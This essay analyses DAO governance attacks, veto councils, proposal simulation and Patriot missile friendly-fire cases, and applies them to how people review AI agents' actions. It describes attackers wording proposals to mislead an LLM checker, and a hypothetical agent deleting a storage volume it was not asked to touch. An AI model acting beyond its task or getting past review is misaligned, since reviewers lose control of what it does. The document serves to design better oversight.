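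The attack on Beanstalk took place at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April 2022. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by Beanstalk's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets. CertiK puts the total loss at about $182 million, which presumably includes Beanstalk's own coins.

Anyone who read the proposal's code during those 24 hours could have seen that it moved assets out. But the wait fell on Easter weekend, and the vote count would have given a reviewer little cause for alarm because the attacker didn't yet have the votes. The delay came before the decisive vote, so the proposal executed as soon as it was approved. A delay after the vote would have defeated this attack, because the attacker had to borrow and repay the money in a single transaction.

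Beanstalk's developers shut down voting after the theft, so they could probably have done so the day before if someone had alerted them. They called the flaw "previously-unknown", but DSHR's Blog (2023) quotes the journalist Corin Faife's report that community members had raised the threat of a governance attack months earlier, on Beanstalk's chat server and at a public question session.

### Tornado Cash: a description that did not match the code

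Tornado Cash is a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. On 20 May 2023, its DAO approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as one it had passed before, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. But the code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO. The attacker took 483,000 of the DAO's tokens and exchanged most of them for about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). On 26 May, the DAO passed the attacker's proposal to return control to its members.

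Reading the code carefully might not have been enough. According to ENS (2026), a DAO discussed below, the contract looked legitimate during review and its behaviour changed after the vote. A specialist could have noticed that the contract could be changed, which is a warning sign whatever the code does at the time. The specialist would have had the voting period to notice this and perhaps another day, since the proposal to return control was due to run a day after it passed.

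Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that DAOs should pay for independent audits, which CertiK sells. He acknowledged that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows down voting. Slower voting matters less, though, when nobody qualified would otherwise read the proposal.

Outsiders sometimes review proposals without being asked. In June 2026, researchers at L2BEAT flagged another Tornado Cash proposal before it could run (Protos, *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*). The proposal pointed to a contract whose source code nobody had published, which was very unusual for this DAO, and the proposer's account had first received money only four days earlier. A reviewer can check both facts in minutes. In August, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had found a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's $1.2 million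 treasury with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

### Compound: a proposal that everyone could read

Compound is a lending service. In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large token holder known as Humpy, asked Compound's DAO to invest 499,000 of its tokens for a year in a product the group had designed. The tokens were worth about $24 million and were 5% of the treasury. Proposal 289 was the group's third attempt. CryptoNewz's *Compound Finance Proposal Sparks Controversy Amid Allegations of Governance Attack* reports that an earlier one requested 92,000 tokens.

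The dispute was about who would control the money. The proposal gave the Golden Boys significant control over the tokens, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, told The Defiant that the plan lacked adequate protections and appeared to be an attempt to steal funds.

Voting opened late on Thursday 25 July and closed on Sunday. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, the final one eight minutes before the close. Both earlier attempts had failed, so opponents probably expected this one to fail too.

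The preparations had been visible for much longer. Over the previous four months, 29 accounts had bought about 564,000 tokens, and the group borrowed another 118,000. Together these almost equal the total vote in favour. The purchases left public records, but members of Compound's forum suspected a holding of only about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real figure. A reviewer could in principle have traced the accounts during those months, but waiting for the vote count left half an hour.

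Some DAOs have rules against late surges in votes. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late. Either rule would have given opponents of the Compound proposal time to respond.

The transfer was due to run on 30 July, two days after the vote. As a precaution, a second proposal, number 290, would have changed who controlled the timelock, but it needed its own vote, and the previous vote had lasted from Thursday night to Sunday. Compound had no one who could veto the transfer. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that the two sides reached a truce and the transfer was cancelled before it ran. The delay helped because the proposer was willing to negotiate, which a thief like the one who attacked Beanstalk would not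 have been.

Compound later appointed a vetoer. Pahari and colleagues argue that a veto of Proposal 289 would have been justified. Humpy's side could reply that it had bought tokens on the open market and won under the published rules. The proposal's code matched its description, so a veto would have had to rest on how the group acquired its votes or what it might do with the money.

### The ENS Security Council

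The Ethereum Name Service, or ENS, lets people use readable names in place of long blockchain addresses. In July 2024, its DAO created a Security Council with the power to cancel proposals. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, the proposal that set it up, explained that buying enough votes to seize the treasury could cost less than the treasury was worth, and that in December 2023 an attacker could have made up to three times the investment. The DAO could already vote to cancel a proposal, but that vote would have to go through the same stages as the attacker's proposal. Compound's opponents ran into this problem a few days later.

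ENS holds every approved proposal for two days, and the council can cancel it during that time. On 20 July 2026, ENS announced that the DAO had approved a new council of eight, five of whom must agree to a cancellation. Its term runs until 16 July 2028. The council may act only if a proposal meets at least one of these conditions:

- It violates a specific article of the ENS constitution.
- It sends treasury assets to someone who gained the right to them through fraud, stolen credentials, a flaw in the proposal system or other unauthorised means.
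- It changes core contracts after a vote won through bribery, vote buying or a flash loan, and the council publishes documents that prove this.
- It passed only because of votes acquired by means such as fraud, a flash loan or secret coordinated buying, or it sends a significant part of the treasury to an account that isn't accountable to the DAO. Reasonable pay for services the DAO has already authorised is exempt.

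A proposal doesn't meet these conditions just by being controversial or unpopular. Compound's Proposal 289 might well have met the last condition, but the council would have had only two days to establish that 29 accounts were working together. A flash-loan attack like Beanstalk's would be easier to recognise, because the loan and the vote appear in the same transaction. The hardest case would be a proposal like Tornado Cash's, if its code still looked harmless when the two days ran out.

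### When the veto itself falls into the wrong hands

The ENS council can cancel any proposal, but it cannot submit or edit proposals, move money or replace one decision with another, so a corrupt council could not take the treasury directly. It could still paralyse the DAO by cancelling every proposal, including one to remove the council's own power. The 2024 proposal described this danger and included an expiry date to address it. After two years, anyone can call a function that ends the council's power unless the DAO has voted to extend it.

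The new council's members have also signed agreements with the ENS Foundation and passed identity and background checks, and any member who knowingly exceeds the mandate can be removed through a set procedure. These measures discourage abuse by members who have something to lose, but they would do much less against an attacker who had stolen five members' keys. The blockchain contract can't check whether a proposal meets the four conditions, so it would carry out any cancellation with five signatures.

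The previous council needed only four signatures. Raising the number makes abuse harder, but it also makes a justified veto harder to complete in two days. Suppose each member independently has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of reading the warning, agreeing and signing in time. Four signatures would arrive in time in about 94% of attacks, and five in about 81%. If each member's chance were 90%, both figures would exceed 99%, so the stricter rule would block few additional justified vetoes as long as members respond reliably.

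The expiry date also nearly left ENS without a veto. In June 2026, a proposal to renew the council failed after Nick Johnson, an ENS co-founder, voted against it. He supported renewal but objected to the proposed members, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder*. Johnson controls an estimated 3.26 million votes, about half of those in active use and more than three times the DAO's minimum turnout. He submitted the replacement proposal and put it to a vote the same day, with the old council due to lose its power on 24 July. One delegate complained that members should have had at least 12 hours to read it first.

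Johnson now has one of the eight seats. He can't cancel anything alone, but his tokens give him great influence over the vote to renew the council's power. The council therefore depends on the voters it is supposed to check.

A veto body's powers can also grow. ENS DAO gave the old council emergency permissions to disable certain compromised contracts, in a proposal that described the change as an expansion of powers. Unlike the veto, these permissions had no time limit. The proposal that activated the new council did not include them.

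The case for accepting these risks is that vetoes have stopped real attacks. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to force a proposal through. Five failed, each because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance, one of the DAOs that lost money, also had a vetoer, who didn't act. The vetoer of another DAO, Venus, cancelled a proposal to take control of its treasury even though most of the votes cast had supported it. Ten cases are too few to estimate how reliable vetoes are, and they don't include attacks that were never attempted because a veto was possible.

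### Running the proposal on a copy of the chain

Uniswap released Governance Seatbelt in January 2022 so that voters could see a proposal's effects without decoding it themselves. The tool makes a temporary copy of the blockchain's current state. It changes the copy's clock and minimum turnout so that the proposal counts as approved, then runs the proposal's code on the copy and records what changes.

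At launch, the tool checked for new proposals every hour, according to Uniswap (2022). The tool's report lists every address the proposal touches and every resulting change, and shows whether each contract's source code is public. According to documentation from Tally, a voting site, the report now also includes a plain-language summary and results from Slither, a program that looks for known kinds of flaw in code. Tally's page for each Uniswap proposal shows a pass, fail or warning for common security checks.

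*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which members of a small DAO, Pepe Cash, approved a proposal to move about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet. The code instead sent more than 12 trillion to an address that the proposer controlled. Simulating the proposal during the vote would have shown the real recipient and amount, and a voter could have compared them with the description in under a minute.

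Seatbelt resembles Caper, which runs an AI agent's command in a sealed copy of its environment and reports the effects. This kind of test suits a blockchain better than most systems because the whole state is public and anyone can repeat the test. Cai and colleagues warn that the previews on some voting sites come from the proposer and that voters can't verify them. Seatbelt's code is public, so voters can run it themselves.

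### What simulation cannot settle

Simulating Compound's Proposal 289 would have shown 499,000 tokens moving to the Golden Boys' product, as the proposal described, but not whether the group would return them after a year or whether 29 accounts were acting together.

A simulation also reflects only the state of the chain at the time it runs. If a payment depends on a market price, the amount may change before the proposal executes. If the code itself can change, a clean result may no longer hold by then. BGD, which adapted Seatbelt for the lending service Aave, reduced this problem by simulating pending proposals again every hour, but this would still miss a change made after the last run.

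Some proposals affect more than one blockchain, but at its release BGD's version simulated only their effects on Ethereum. The notes for *governance seatbelt*, a version adapted for the Arbitrum network, list an unsupported chain and incorrect times among its known problems. A report that omits some of a proposal's effects could be worse than no report if voters take it to mean that the proposal is safe.

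Finally, someone has to act on the report. Unlock's voting site displayed the three ownership transfers, and the proposal still passed. The attacker may have cast most of the yes votes, in which case better information would have helped only by getting more opponents to vote.

### A model that compares the description with the effects

Cai and colleagues combined simulation with a language model. Their system reconstructs each DAO's rules from past transactions, simulates each proposal from submission to execution, and gives the model the resulting actions and the proposal's description. The model must quote the passage that justifies each action, and the system flags any action for which there is no such passage.

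Asking the model for a quote helped it find many more mismatches. When the researchers only asked it whether the description and the actions matched, it found 46.6% of the mismatches. The full system found 98.3%, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. The share of false warnings would be higher where mismatches are rarer.

Most mismatches between a proposal's description and its code aren't attacks. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, Cai and colleagues identified 69 as clearly malicious and another 475 as irresponsible. The projects concerned have confirmed nine of the 69. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) used a stricter standard and found that about 90% of 25,051 proposals lacked a clear and consistent description of their code. Its method flagged all 13 malicious proposals from known attacks, but this is weak evidence that it can distinguish malicious proposals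 from others, because a check that flagged 90% of proposals at random would catch all 13 about a quarter of the time.

An attacker can also write the description to mislead the model. A vague sentence saying that "management responsibilities may be adjusted as needed" might seem to justify handing over control of the whole DAO. For high-risk actions such as this, Cai and colleagues' system therefore requires the description to give a specific address, amount or named operation. In their tests, the system withstood about 80% of attempts by an attacker who had partial knowledge of it and kept revising the description. Because the researchers have published the system's instructions, an attacker can test descriptions on a copy before submitting a proposal.

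## Patriot missile crews and laboratory studies of time pressure

Voters in a DAO usually have days to examine a proposal, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system sometimes had about a minute to decide whether an object on their radar was an enemy missile. They shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and several official inquiries examined how the shootdowns happened.

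Patriot's radar detects an object, its software classifies it, and the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. In semi-automatic mode, the system then fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

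Researchers who study aircraft cockpits call prior approval "management by consent" (the machine can't act until a person says yes) and an objection window "management by exception" (the machine acts unless a person says no).

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which flew too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception. Hawley thinks its apparent success made the Army complacent.

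### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The Patriot system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired a missile at the aircraft, killing both airmen instantly.

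The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

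The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. That is longer than the median decision time with any of the four approval interfaces Hossain and colleagues tested, so the crew probably had time to read what was on the screen. But everything the inquiry describes on the screen supported the same wrong conclusion. Information from elsewhere might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.

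If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the Tornado would probably have survived. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

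### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley says they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

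The batteries' agreement was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. The batteries' reports may therefore have had the same cause. If so, a second report added little evidence.

Accounts differ on what the command centre did next. According to Central Command's summary, it ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

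If Hawley is right, the officer gave consent without meaning to. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes similar accidents in aviation, where the same input does different things depending on the mode. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in another mode and applied the input as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

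An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interception after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Misclassification and failed review

In both cases the software made a wrong classification and people then failed to stop it. The table lists the software and human failures separately, using Hawley's version of the F/A-18 order.

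| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | An aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile track with no missile behind it |
| Likely causes | Broad criteria, faulty IFF equipment | Interference between radars |
| What people decided | The crew launched | The officer ordered the launchers to ready |
| What might have changed the decision | A wider picture of air traffic, or a delay | Knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode |

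Better software could reduce misclassification but probably not eliminate it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, compared the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged with about 41,000 coalition flights. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would produce two misclassified aircraft.

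The crews' alarms were nevertheless more reliable than the stops in the first section's hypothetical gate, where only about one in 12 was correct. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles. About 82% of the alarms that led to a launch were genuine, though this excludes any alarms that crews rejected. Because trusting the system was usually right, it is hard to teach people when they shouldn't trust it.

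Hawley blames the failures of review partly on automation bias, in which operators stop monitoring properly and follow the machine's recommendations without thinking. They then approve actions they should reject under management by consent, or fail to veto them under management by exception.

He has good evidence that the Army encouraged this. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but operator training didn't include that finding. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

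Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown less well than it might seem to, though. The term implies that the crew overlooked evidence against the machine's recommendation, but the inquiry doesn't describe any such evidence on their display. A more sceptical crew might have waited or asked headquarters for help, but reading the same screen more carefully would probably have led to the same decision.

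### Would better operators have helped?

The inquiries and later studies disagree about how much to expect from operators. The Defense Science Board wanted to give them more control, supported by new software, displays and training. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could have done little, because they had so little time and information with which to override a classification. It puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Operators could give feedback only near the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

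Hawley accepts much of this criticism of the design process, but he also thinks expertise matters. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls. After 2003, the Army changed its training to include incidents like these and taught crews how to question a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, so training on known failures seems to help less with new ones.

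More time alone doesn't solve the problem either. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had four minutes between an Iranian airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, according to *Machine Failing*. Several of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. They may have misread its decreasing distance as its altitude, or the ship's computer may have given them data on another plane after reassigning a tracking number. Four minutes is enough time to read a display, but it helps little if nobody realises that the data is for another plane.

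After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was management by consent, with the decision moved to someone outside the battery. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there often isn't time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Patriot fired at no more aircraft, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

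### What pilots miss under consent and exception

Aviation researchers have tested how well people supervise automation in less dangerous conditions. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions, which the pilots could refuse.

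Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others, the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the display design.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation carried out the instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

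Time pressure therefore made an existing weakness worse. The participants missed many conflicts even though they were pilots doing familiar work. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it doesn't show whether pilots would catch more or fewer conflicts under management by exception.

According to Olson's review of cockpit research, pilots who mostly monitor the automation and step in if something goes wrong make fewer wrong control inputs, because they make fewer inputs, but they more often fail to act when they should. They also tend to check only the indications that would confirm what they expect. When a pilot changes the landing runway, for example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

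People can miss relevant information even when it is on their screen. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that showed evidence of an error still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. A long list of tool-call arguments could easily have the same effect.

Management by exception also requires the supervisor to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes. A controller who intervenes early may disrupt flights that needed no intervention, while one who waits has better evidence but less time to act.

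*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots. Most of them strongly favoured management by consent, in which the automation needs their approval before it acts, usually because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when they were busy, or when the task was less critical. But when people are short of time, letting the machine act without them removes the delay without making them any better at spotting mistakes.

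### What carries over to software agents

Unlike the Patriot crews, a person reviewing an AI agent's action can usually wait. If the missile had been real, a ten-minute delay could have killed the crew. Holding an agent's request to delete a database for that long usually does no harm beyond delaying the work. A short review window is therefore mostly the developer's choice, except in urgent cases such as locking a stolen account.

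Wrong refusals are also usually less harmful when reviewing agents than they were for a Patriot crew, who might die along with the troops they were protecting if they wrongly refused to fire. Wrongly refusing an agent's tool call usually causes a retry or a delay. Reviewers of agents can therefore reasonably refuse far more often when they're unsure, though the experiments described earlier suggest that many don't.

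US Patriot units had 11 engagements in about a month, spread over as many as 40 batteries, so most crews probably never fired. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A developer using a coding agent may instead get too many prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions. Reducing the number of prompts should help with fatigue, but the Patriot cases suggest there can also be too few, because someone who reviews one action a month may forget how the system works.

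Patriot operators were also full-time soldiers with formal training, while most people who approve an agent's actions have had none. The soldiers weren't necessarily better prepared, because part of their training taught them to trust the system. A company that trains reviewers by walking them through hundreds of correct proposals could have the same effect. The training would work better if it included false alarms and violations, and varied them so that reviewers don't just memorise the examples.

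The most directly applicable finding is that people miss actions that go beyond what they expected. An agent asked to fix a login problem may also delete a storage volume, much as a flight computer asked to change the runway may delete altitude restrictions. In both cases, the person is checking whether the requested task is going well. An approval prompt could counter this by listing the effects the user didn't ask for, so the reviewer doesn't have to think to look for them.

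Users of AI agents could also make mode errors. A user who clicks "continue" may want the agent to keep planning, while the software treats the click as permission to run the plan. The button's label should state the action that will follow, such as "delete 214 files now", and the software should require a separate approval if the mode has changed since the prompt appeared.

None of this establishes how long a reviewer needs. No published experiment seems to have given people different amounts of time to review the same AI agent actions and measured how many violations they caught. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests, but the extra information alone could explain the improvement. To separate the effects of time and information, researchers could show everyone the same prompts and randomly assign review windows,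 such as 15 seconds, 30 seconds, two minutes and no limit. They would also need to keep violations rare and record unanswered prompts separately, since too short a window may lead to careless approvals in one system and no answer in another.
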